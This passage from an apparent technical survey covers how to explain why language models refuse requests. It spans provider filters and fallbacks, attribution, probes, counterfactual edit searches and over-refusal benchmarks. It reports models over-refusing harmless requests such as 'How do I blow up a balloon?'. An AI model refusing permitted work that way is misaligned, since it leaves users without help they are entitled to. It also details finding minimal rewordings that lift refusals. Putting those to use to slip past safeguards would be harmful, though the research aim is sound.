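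Filters can also react to text that the user never wrote. A filter is typically a separate classifier that checks what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that the checks for its Claude Fable 5 model cover everything the model reads, including stored memories, files, web search results and content from connected services.

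Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API now get more information about a block than they used to. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals*, the response marked a classifier's block as a refusal and included no further message. By 2026, according to *Refusals and fallback*, it normally included a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Both can be empty if the refusal fits no named category. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can set off four of the five categories. The category might explain why the cybersecurity filter blocked a request rather than the biology filter, but it doesn't identify the words responsible or a change that would have led to an answer.

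It may also be unclear whether a filter caused the refusal. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a classifier's block, which is labelled "refusal", from the model's own refusal, which arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, however, says that both carry the label. If the guide is right, a response labelled "refusal" with no category could come from either. A response with no output tokens suggests that the filter acted before the model wrote anything, whereas a block partway through a reply means that the model had already begun to respond.

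When a request is blocked on Fable 5, Claude's apps by default pass it to a less capable Opus model, which may answer it. Anthropic says the user sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered. If the user asks why Fable 5 refused and Opus answered, much of the explanation is that Anthropic sets different safeguards for the two models.

The switch can also confound an experiment. Developers can turn on a similar fallback in the API, and for about an hour after a switch, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. A researcher who tried one wording before the switch and another after it would be comparing two models as well as two wordings. To avoid this, she would have to check the model name in each response.

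With OpenAI's models, the cause may be the account's history. OpenAI's *safety checks* describes a classifier that grades requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly get a high risk grade, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning, and it can later end the organisation's access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access, which developers see as an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the organisation doesn't give each user a separate identifier, everyone in it may lose access. A person could therefore get an error on a harmless question because of what a colleague asked, and the wording of the harmless question wouldn't explain it.

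ChatGPT users may see a notice that a request needs additional checks, or a message such as "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says these can depend on recent account activity as well as the request. It also says in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an additional check does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation. Users can tell from the notice that a safeguard was involved, but not what set it off.

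Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections that are always active and filters for four kinds of content, such as harassment, with thresholds that app developers can adjust. One app may therefore block a request that another app passes to the same model. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a block produces an error with a code for the reason, but the code "safety" covers both blocked requests and blocked replies, so a developer can't tell from the code alone whether the model had produced an answer. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists "other" and "unspecified" among the possible reasons for rejecting a prompt.

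Even clear evidence that a filter blocked a request doesn't show that the model would have answered it. The model might have refused too, just as either of two trigger words can be enough to cause a refusal. The provider could test this by running the request with the filter off, but an outsider could not.

### Ten questions and the access they need

For some of these questions, the evidence in the last column may be good enough in practice, especially where rival explanations predict clearly different replies.

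| Question | Foil | Access needed | Best evidence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse the balloon question when it answers one about baking bread? | An answer, as for the bread question | Freedom to send edited requests | Words that go together with refusal in a log of past replies |
| Why did it refuse this time, having answered the same question a minute ago? | The earlier answer | The full inputs, token probabilities and random draws for both runs | The refusal rate over many repeats |
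| Why did it refuse rather than give partial help? | A reply with some of the steps | The probabilities of alternative replies | How often partial help appears when the question is repeated |
| Did it refuse because it took the question to be dangerous, or only because of the words "blow up"? | A refusal with no estimate of danger behind it | Activations, both to read and to change | Replies to many requests in which wording and danger vary separately |
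| Why did one sibling refuse when the other answered? | The other sibling's answer | Both sets of training data and the means to retrain | The developers' account of how the training differed, and a comparison of many replies |
| Which training examples made the model refuse? | An answer from a model trained without them | The training data and the means to retrain | Similar examples in public datasets, and stock phrases in the model's replies |
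| Why did the toy shop's assistant refuse when the same model answers elsewhere? | The answer elsewhere | The hidden instructions and filter settings | Whether the assistant also refuses other harmless questions unrelated to the shop |
| Did a filter block the request, or did the model refuse it? | A refusal written by the model | The provider's logs and a run with the filter off | Error codes, policy categories and the number of output tokens |
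| Why did one customer get an error when another got an answer to the same question? | The other customer's answer | The provider's records of both accounts | The error code and any warning from the provider |
| Why does the new version answer a question that the old one refused? | Another refusal | Both versions' training data and filter settings, and the means to retrain | Release notes, and the same set of requests run on both versions |

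## Explanations built on correlation

The easiest way to explain a refusal is to observe the model processing the request without changing anything. A researcher with the model's weights can score each word of the balloon question for its influence on the reply, predict the refusal from the activations, or look up which words received the most attention. The results correlate with refusal, but it is less clear which of them are causal evidence. Researchers usually class some methods as observational even though they involve deleting words and running the model again.

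### Scoring words for "I'm sorry" rather than "Here"

Attribution methods give each word of the input a score for its contribution to the output, and many of them use gradients. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient gives the rate at which an output score would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. The method known as gradient × input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results:

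$$S(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y_t \mid x)\cdot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th input token, and $q(y_t \mid x)$ is the model's score for $y_t$, the token it produced.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show why this often explains little. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the early language model GPT-2 continues with "barking", and ordinary saliency usually gives the highest score to the word just before, "from". That word does matter, because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would matter just as much for "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore choose a foil $y_f$ and take the gradient of the difference between the two scores:

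$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)\cdot x_i$$

With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does.

The difference is the right quantity for a contrastive question because it fixes the odds between the two tokens. Dividing one token's probability by the other's cancels the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\log\frac{p(y_t)}{p(y_f)} = q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$$

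A word that raises both scores equally leaves these odds unchanged.

Suppose the model can open its reply to the balloon question only with "I'm sorry" or "Here", and treat each opening as one token, along with the words "blow up". Let the embedding of "blow up" be $(1, 2)$. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the "I'm sorry" score, the ordinary saliency of "blow up" is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$. If the gradient for the "Here" score is $(0.3, -0.4)$, the difference between the gradients is $(0.2, 0.9)$, and the contrastive saliency is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.0$. The contrastive score is higher because "blow up" also pushes down the score of the helpful opening. The whole question might come out like this:

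| Part of the question | Saliency for "I'm sorry" | Saliency for "Here" | Contrastive saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I" | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| "blow up" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| "a balloon" | 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| "?" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The question mark has the highest ordinary score for the refusal, but it supports "Here" almost as much, since either kind of reply can follow a question. "How do I" has a positive ordinary score but a negative contrastive score, because it supports instructions more than an apology.

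If the model's scores were sums of these contributions, the total difference of 0.85 would give "I'm sorry" a probability of about 0.7, and removing "blow up" would cut that to about 0.24. Real networks' scores are not such simple sums. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is $\min(1, a)$, where $a$ measures how alarming a word is, and the word has $a = 3$. A slight change in $a$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the word gets no credit, although removing it would reduce the tendency from 1 to 0. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the average is $1/3$, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer of 1.

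The choice of tokens also matters, because the first token doesn't always show whether a reply is a refusal. "I'm" can also begin "I'm happy to help", and a helpful reply might start with "Blowing up a balloon is easy" instead of "Here". One of Kim and Kim's models learned a stock apology, whose first token is a fair stand-in for refusing. The other learned to refuse by giving reasons only, so there may be no single token to explain.

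### Checking the scores against the expected word

Yin and Neubig tested their method on grammar, where the decisive word is known in advance. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 types of contrast, the contrastive scores generally matched the decisive words better than the ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. In most cases, the advantage grew with the distance between the decisive word and the predicted one. This is encouraging for explaining refusals, since the offending phrase may come early in a long request.

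*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement to assess attribution methods, because no rule of grammar determines which word decided a refusal. Its benchmark has 340 harmless requests, each annotated with the words that may cause a refusal. The paper tests whether these methods pick out the annotated words in Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP, which masks many combinations of tokens and divides the effect among the tokens, scored highest, at 0.82. Integrated gradients scored 0.76, and feature ablation, which masks one token at a time, scored 0.71.

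These figures measure agreement with what annotators expected to cause a refusal, which may differ from what actually caused it. If an annotator marked "kill" but the model refused because of "How to", a method that correctly identified "How to" would score lower. The model also complied with 91.6% of the harmless requests before any correction, so there were few refusals to explain.

Joshi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, that some saliency maps change little when researchers randomise the network's weights. Such a map can't explain what a model learned in training, even if it highlights exactly the words a person would have picked.

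### Probes that predict a refusal

A probe for refusal takes the activations $h$ at some point before the reply and turns them into a probability:

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to most of her recorded refusals and answers. She measures accuracy on the rest, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training set. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of over-refusal, fits a separate probe at every layer to find the layer where refusals and answers are easiest to tell apart. It uses the activations just before the model predicts its first reply token.

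*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a probe that predicts refusals from the last layer's activations at the end of the model's reasoning. The probe was built from 5,234 labelled replies to harmful, harmless and over-refusal requests, and it was 89.2% accurate on test data. Refusals made up 52% of the replies, so always guessing "refusal" would have been right about half the time. The result shows that refusal is predictable at that point, but it gives less insight into the cause, because a model that reasons in writing may already have written that it should decline.

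The origin of the requests can also inflate a probe's accuracy. A dataset might draw half its requests from a collection of harmful questions, of which the model refuses 90%, and half from a collection of everyday questions, of which it refuses 10%. A probe that detected only which collection a request came from, perhaps from its length or phrasing, would predict refusal correctly 90% of the time. Testing the probe on randomly held-out examples wouldn't expose this, because they come from the same two collections.

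Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this kind of problem in probes that predict whether a request is malicious, a task closely related to predicting refusal. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing had been causing errors.

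Vocabulary also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", 40% to 80% of the time. But when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time on the four datasets tested, so they could make a distinction that the probes had missed.

Another of their checks deserves wider use. Probes trained on base models, which have had no safety tuning, were as accurate on familiar data as probes trained on the tuned versions, so they were picking up something that safety tuning had not created. A researcher with a refusal probe could run the same check by feeding the requests to the base model and training a second probe to predict the tuned model's refusals. If the second probe did equally well, the first would show mainly that the refused requests look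 different from the others.

Even a probe that tracks the coming refusal may track only its wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a probe that separates questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B declines from those it answers wrongly. The model declines for lack of knowledge, not for safety. Nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe had learned to detect that the model was about to write this. The author discovered this by passing the probe's weights through the model's output layer, as if they were activations, and finding that they favoured the vocabulary of that opening. A simpler method, subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other, picked up the topics of the questions instead.

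Better experimental design can remove some of these confounds. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended single words to 96 prompts. They used 24 harmful-sounding words, each paired with a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" with "garden". Subtracting the activations for the neutral version from those for the harmful-sounding version cancels most of the prompt's own contribution, including its topic and style. The average difference gives a direction. On prompts and words not used to compute it, the words that moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations further along this direction also tended to raise refusal more. After adjustment for differences between prompts and between words, the rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

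*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares distances between activations instead. It defines refusal triggers as the harmless cues left in a harmful training example after the openly harmful words are removed. Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers than those they accepted. The models may have learned to refuse in response to these cues, but the refused requests could also be closer just because they share topics with the triggers, since topic affects activations too.

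### Where the model's attention goes

Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one token to another. At each position, an attention head (one of many units that do this in parallel) computes a weight $\alpha_j$ for every token so far and adds up the tokens' contents $v_j$ in those proportions:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

Attention weights are easy to display as highlighting over the request. Strong highlighting on "blow up" as the model starts its apology doesn't prove that the phrase caused the apology, though research from 2024 that Zhang and colleagues cite does trace over-refusal to shortcut attention on harmful words.

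Their own results for Qwen3.5-4B go against this. At the end of the user's message, harmful-sounding words received no more attention than their neutral counterparts (7.17 against 7.36, summed over 128 heads), a difference well within the margin of error. None of the attention statistics they tried had a correlation with the change in refusal above 0.13 in absolute value, compared with 0.65 for the reading from the activations.

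Under the formula, a word could matter without attracting extra attention, because two words can have the same weight $\alpha_j$ but different contents $v_j$. Zhang and colleagues could tell harmful-sounding words from neutral ones by their contents with 92% to 98% accuracy. Direct attention to the word accounted for about 1% of the shift along the refusal-related direction, while most of the shift came from other parts of the network in its later layers.

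This is only one model, and it is unusual in that only 8 of its 32 layers use standard attention, so the earlier finding may well hold for the models it concerned. But any attention analysis needs the neutral twin as a control, because a word that looks out of place may draw attention regardless of its meaning.

### Whether deleting a word is still observation

Joshi and colleagues classify saliency maps, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP as associative, along with LIME, which perturbs a text many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. They reason that none of these methods intervenes on the process that generates the data. Yet their list of interventions includes changes to the prompt, written $do(x := x')$, so deleting "blow up" from a prompt and running the model again would count as an intervention.

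Yin and Neubig's third method does exactly that. It blanks out one input token at a time and measures how far the gap between target and foil shrinks:

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) - \big(q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i}) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. This is interventional evidence by Joshi and colleagues' own definition, and so is feature ablation. SHAP and LIME, when they run the model on altered texts, summarise the results of many interventions.

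SHAP can detect causes that deleting one word at a time misses, such as two trigger words that are each enough for a refusal. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, averages each word's effect over the orders in which the two could be added to a text with neither. Whichever word is added first produces the refusal and the second adds nothing, so each gets $1/2$.

These methods can still intervene on the wrong thing. Deleting words can leave a request no one would send, such as "How do I a balloon?", and the model may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words. A SHAP score also depends on what the researcher puts in place of a deleted word. Joshi and colleagues therefore have good reason to distrust the scores as answers to "which word was responsible?", but the problem is the choice of intervention rather than the lack of one.

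Gradients are harder to classify as observational or interventional. The researcher never runs an altered input, but a gradient is not a correlation across many requests either. Because the model is a known function, the gradient is the exact effect, per unit, of a tiny change to one embedding with everything else held fixed. It therefore supports an interventional claim about tiny changes without an experiment. However, an embedding slightly different from that of "blow up" is usually not the embedding of any word, so no user could make the change. A gradient only approximates the effect of deleting or replacing the phrase, as Yin and Neubig acknowledge.

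Attention weights, distances between activations, probe predictions and regressions of refusals on a model's internal features are clearly associative, because the researcher observes the model's computation without changing it.

### Screening before experiments

Gradients are attractive mainly because they take little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the network score every word in a request. Deleting words one at a time takes one run per word, and an exact Shapley calculation takes one run per combination of words, which is more than a million runs for a 20-word request. It makes sense to use gradients to choose candidate words and then test only those with the slower methods.

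*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this strategy to a model's internal features. It uses attribution to shortlist features that seem to matter for refusal, then steers them to see whether refusals change.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar with words. They appended 71,583 different words, one at a time, to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses, and scored each word by how far it moved the activations along their direction. This takes about 3.4 million readings but no generated replies. They repeated the process on a smaller scale for seven other models. They then took about 250 harmless requests from an over-refusal benchmark and replaced the highest-scoring word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word that scored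 near zero.

Some of that drop may come from changes in meaning, since two automatic judges accepted only 33% and 53% of the rewrites as requests for the same thing. Among the rewrites that both judges accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points.

The screening also produced false leads. Zhang and colleagues made another table for Qwen3.5-4B from ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses, and "proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in it. When the researchers appended those words to new prompts, the refusal rate did not change.

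## Changing the request to see when the refusal stops

Word scores only pick out candidates. Testing whether a word matters requires changing it and sending the request again, which any user can do. Researchers have automated this test with programs that search for the smallest edit that changes a model's reply. Finding such an edit is fairly easy, but showing that it explains the refusal takes more work.

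### The smallest edit that gets an answer

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, give an exact definition for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. They treat an input as a set $\tau$ of facts about its features. For a request, these could be "the first word is 'How'", "the second word is 'do'" and so on. If the classifier's verdict is $\pi$, a contrastive explanation is a set of facts $\rho \subseteq \tau$ such that

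$$\tau \setminus \rho \not\models \pi$$

and no smaller part of $\rho$ will do. In words, the facts outside $\rho$ don't guarantee the verdict, so some change to the features in $\rho$ would alter it.

Suppose we treat "blow up" as a single feature, and the model answers once we change it to "inflate". Then {"blow up"} is a minimal set. The larger set {"blow up", "balloon"} isn't, because changing "blow up" was enough. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one possible, since a set of three words can be minimal even if changing a single word outside it would also have lifted the refusal.

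Small sets like these can expose a shortcut. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Changing a single pixel in a real image of a 6 could change its classification, and many of the pixels that affected the result were near the edge. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them.

Their software could list every minimal set because it worked on small tree-based classifiers that it could translate into logic. Doing this for a language model with billions of weights would be far harder, so researchers search by trial and error instead.

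### How CELL searches for an edit

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, describe a search that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $y_0$ the reply, the aim is to find an edited prompt $x$ with reply $y$ that solves

$$\min_{x} f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_0, y_0, y) \ge \delta$$

Here $f$ counts the replacements made to the prompt, $g$ scores how far the reply has changed in whatever respect the user cares about, and $\delta$ is the change required. The simpler of their two algorithms, m-CELL, works as follows:

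1. Split the prompt into pieces of one or more words.
2. Hide one piece and have a second, smaller language model fill the gap. Do this separately for each piece.
3. Send all the edited prompts to the model under study and score the replies.
4. If the best score reaches $\delta$, stop and report that edit.
5. Otherwise keep the best edit and return to step 2 with the pieces that are still unchanged.

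A prompt with $n$ pieces can take up to $n(n+1)/2$ queries, which is 28 for the seven words of the balloon question and 125,250 for a 500-word document. The second algorithm, CELL, therefore sets a fixed limit on the number of queries. It starts from several edited prompts, some made from the original and some from earlier edits, and tries variations of each. It then drops the less successful ones and uses more queries on the rest. The number of queries levelled off as documents got longer.

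Neither algorithm guarantees the smallest edit. If a request contains two words that are each enough to cause a refusal, m-CELL may change something irrelevant before it has changed both. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a remedy for classifiers that also applies here. It restores the original features one by one and keeps each restoration that leaves the new verdict in place. This leaves only the changes that the new reply depends on.

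Luss and colleagues tested their algorithms on 500 prompts from a collection of moral questions, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. When the goal was a reply that contradicted the original, CELL succeeded on 58% to 79% of prompts, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. The edits changed about 19% to 32% of the words. In a separate comparison, CELL produced a contradiction 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% when a Llama model proposed the edit itself.

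These figures don't tell us how well CELL would explain refusals, because the experiments didn't measure refusal. An apology and a list of steps for inflating a balloon don't contradict each other as statements, so the contradiction score could miss the change. A more suitable score would be the fall in the chance of a refusal:

$$g = p(\text{refusal} \mid x_0) - p(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

This would also guide the search better than a yes-or-no score, which stays at zero until an edit succeeds.

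A search with this score might produce the following results for the balloon question. The numbers are invented for a model that samples its replies.

| Question | Refusals in 10 runs | Asks for the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up a balloon? | 8 | (original) |
| How can I blow up a balloon? | 7 | Yes |
| How do I blow up a football? | 8 | No, but similar |
| How do I inflate a balloon? | 3 | Yes |
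| How do I paint a balloon? | 0 | No |

CELL would choose "paint", even though the user didn't ask about painting a balloon, because it replaces as little of the question as "inflate" does and lowers the refusal rate more.

### What makes an edit a sound explanation

An edit that tests whether a request's wording caused the refusal must keep the request's meaning. One way to check this is to see whether the same answer would satisfy both versions. Instructions for inflating a balloon would satisfy someone who asked how to blow one up, so changing "blow up" to "inflate" tests the wording. Changing it to "paint" also changes the activity, so if the refusal stops, the cause could be either the phrase "blow up" or something about the activity.

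One of Luss and colleagues' examples has this weakness. A Llama model gave an uninformative reply when asked about the worst part of its job, but an informative one when asked about the most important part. They attribute the difference to guardrails, and they may well be right, but the edited question asks for something else, so we can't tell whether the model would have answered a request for the same criticism in milder words.

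Changing a request's meaning, for example by replacing "balloon" with "house", can help test whether the model responds to meaning at all. If the refusal rate rises, the meaning may matter, although the word "house" itself could also have caused the increase.

The edited request should also be something a person might write. CELL's second model usually helps by filling the gap with words that fit. Deleting words is more likely to produce an unnatural request, but a good comparison can reduce the problem. Kim and Kim removed words one at a time from harmless questions, measured how much each removal changed the probabilities for the reply's first token, and sorted the results by hand according to the kind of word that mattered. For the sibling model that refused the balloon question, risky-looking words mattered in 48 of 79 cases and words central to the meaning in only 7. For the other sibling,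 words central to the meaning mattered in 78 cases. Since both models received the same broken sentences, bad grammar alone can't easily explain the difference. But the first-token probabilities can change without the model switching from refusing to answering.

An edit needs controls, because almost any rewording may change the refusal rate a little. In the invented table, "How can I" is a control for "inflate" because it is an equally small change that leaves the suspicious phrase in place. Zhang and colleagues replaced words that scored near zero for the same purpose. As a further example, Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the start of every test question. This had small and inconsistent effects, and the gap between the siblings remained, so inviting the model to reason first was evidently not enough to get an answer.

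### How many runs a comparison needs

In the invented example, the model refused the original question in 8 of 10 runs and the "inflate" version in 3 of 10. This looks like a large effect, but chance could produce a difference of this size. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 11 refusals in 20 runs as given and asks how often a random division of them between the two versions would be at least this uneven:

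$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{3} + \binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{1}\right]}{\binom{20}{11}} = \frac{11{,}720}{167{,}960} \approx 0.07$$

The factor of 2 includes equally uneven divisions in the other direction. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is inconclusive.

The edit may still have an effect. If the true refusal rates were 80% and 30%, ten runs of each version would give a $p$ below 0.05 only about 43% of the time. More runs make such a difference easier to detect. With 16 refusals in 20 runs against 6 in 20, $p$ falls to about 0.004.

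An automated search creates a further problem because it tries many edits and reports the best. Suppose the model refuses every version of the question 80% of the time, so no edit makes any difference. Any given edit would still have about a 3% chance of producing five or fewer refusals in ten runs. Across 28 edits, the chance that at least one does so is about 61%. The researcher should therefore test the best edit again on fresh runs and ignore the runs used to choose it.

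Greedy decoding removes this randomness, so one run of each version shows what the model does with those exact words. But a claim about "blow up" in general requires testing many requests that contain the phrase, not repeating one request, even if the model samples. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 60 questions ten times each and found that most of the variation in the effects came from real differences between questions. Adding questions would therefore have improved the precision more than adding runs.

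### Test sets with matched safe and unsafe requests

The standard collection of such requests is *XSTest* (2023), which contains 250 harmless requests with alarming wording and 200 harmful requests for contrast. The harmful half is there because a model could do perfectly on the harmless half by never refusing anything. A simple way to combine the two is Youden's index:

$$J = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless})$$

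This score is 1 for a model that refuses all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

The original 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. Two versions of Llama 2 refused harmless requests most often, and neither fully complied with any harmful one. One Mistral model answered nearly all the harmless requests, but also most of the harmful ones. When the researchers gave it a protective system prompt, it refused far more of the harmful requests and more of the harmless ones.

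OR-Bench followed with a much larger set of 80,000 prompts. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *RefusalBench* that OR-Bench covered 32 models from eight families and found that safer models tended to over-refuse more. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues expanded the XSTest format to twelve types of request. Their set also includes 240 harmful requests, and a companion set places requests in longer conversations.

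More recent results suggest that the older test sets have become easy for commercial models. In 2026, Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections through six such models and described the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. Research models can still do poorly. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 9.2% of XSTest's harmless requests and 76.0% of the harmful ones, for a $J$ of about 0.67.

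Compliance rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on who or what judges the replies. Kim and Kim applied several standards to the same replies to XSTest's harmless requests. By the laxer automatic standard, 81% of the replies were compliant, compared with 71% by the stricter one and 74% according to human raters. A difference of ten percentage points between two papers could be due entirely to how the replies were judged.

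Weidener and colleagues took matching further in their own test, which has 47 groups of three requests about protein design. Within each group, the task stays broadly the same, but the protein ranges from an ordinary human one to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They sent each request five times to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Five runs show little about a single request (four refusals out of five against one out of five gives a $p$ of about 0.21), but each model's overall refusal rate is based on 141 requests.

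The total refusal rate was a poor guide to how well a model distinguished the groups. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. As in the toy model, a high refusal rate can come from sensitivity to harm or from a general readiness to refuse.

The example printed by Weidener and colleagues varies more than the protein, although they say that only the protein changes within a group. One version asks for a "protocol" and another for a "methodology", and the two name different software. These differences may be harmless, and a check of the vocabulary found no technical terms exclusive to one risk level, but the groups are not strictly minimal pairs. If a model refused one version and answered the other, the safest next step would be to swap only the name of the protein and run both again.

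### The same request in different surroundings

A user can also keep the request the same and change the text that comes before it. If the reply changes, the wording of the request can't explain the difference, though it may have contributed to both replies.

Weidener and colleagues tested 36 of their requests on five models, using four alternative versions of the operator's system prompt. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Nearly all the Anthropic refusals carried the same policy code, so the researchers attributed them to the service used to access the models rather than to the models' weights. If a separate filter made these decisions, it might well have ignored the system prompt.

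A small change in the operator's instructions can also affect refusals. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compared the effects of many personas on several models and found that personas with similar meanings could lead to different refusal rates. Any change in wording is likely to cause some variation, so the study included control personas. Only three categories varied more than the controls in every model: ideologies, political figures and certain professions.

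Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect to examples in the training data. Kim and Kim put a few sample exchanges before each question they gave to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety tuning. When the sample refusals opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, the model answered 52% of XSTest's harmless requests. When they gave only the reasons, it answered 81%. With either kind of sample, it complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the apology must have affected its answers only through the text of the prompt.

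Some studies vary what the user says about themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. Some prompts began by stating that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the user who said he was Black than the one who said he was White, after adjustment for differences between the sentences. It was 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean user.

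Across all conditions, only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright policy refusals. The rest were evasions with no obvious link to safety, such as asking the user for the full prompt. That is an understandable reply to half a sentence, so the model may often have misunderstood the task. The stated identity still seems to have affected how often the model refused, which is unfair to the user whatever the reason.

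Haq and Saldías also point to 706 sentences that the model completed in some conditions but not in others, and conclude that the stated identity triggered the refusals. The average gap is better evidence, because the model received each sentence only once per condition. If it sampled its replies, some sentences would have had mixed outcomes regardless of the stated identity.

A good control for this is to compare users who share an identity. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) did so by generating several sets of self-introductions for the same group. For politically sensitive requests, the results did not differ significantly between these sets, so differences between groups were more plausibly due to identity. For requests for censored information they did differ, so the details of an introduction could matter as well as the identity. The study also found that ChatGPT used more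 stock refusal phrases with users who gave no introduction, but didn't refuse them more often overall. A researcher who counted only phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have mistaken this difference in wording for a difference in how often ChatGPT refused.

The language of the request is harder to test this way, because a translation changes every word at once. If a model refused the balloon question in English but answered it in French, the cause might be less safety tuning in French, or it might be that the usual French verb for inflating a balloon, "gonfler", has nothing to do with explosions. Asking "How do I inflate a balloon?" in English would help separate the two explanations.

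Even an innocuous earlier message can change how often a model complies. Each of Jordan's 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about one of a class of real institutions. In one condition, the user asked only that question. In another, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the same class of institution, then asked the original question in identical words. All nine models complied less often after the factual question, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's compliance rate fell the most, from 46.0% to 11.5%. For two models, the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

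Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if two judges agreed that it was, so partial answers and requests for clarification lowered the compliance rate, as refusals did. Jordan also selected the questions because Claude Opus 5 sometimes refused them, so they may be unusually sensitive to context. Still, the comparison shows that a refusal in the middle of a conversation may not recur in a new one, so explaining it requires the whole conversation and not just the last message.

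### When many edits work

Suppose a model refuses a request but answers it if the user replaces "blow up", rephrases "How do I", adds a sentence about a birthday party or starts a new conversation. It seems arbitrary to call any one of these changes the reason for the refusal. Critics of counterfactual explanations can fairly say that the search returns whichever edit it finds first.

Ignatiev and colleagues offer a partial answer. They define minimal sufficient sets, which are features that guarantee the verdict as long as they stay the same, alongside the minimal sets of features whose change would alter the verdict. They prove that each kind determines the other. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every set that could alter the verdict, since otherwise someone could change the verdict without changing anything in the sufficient set. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly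 the sets that meet this condition and would stop meeting it if any feature were removed, which computer scientists call minimal hitting sets.

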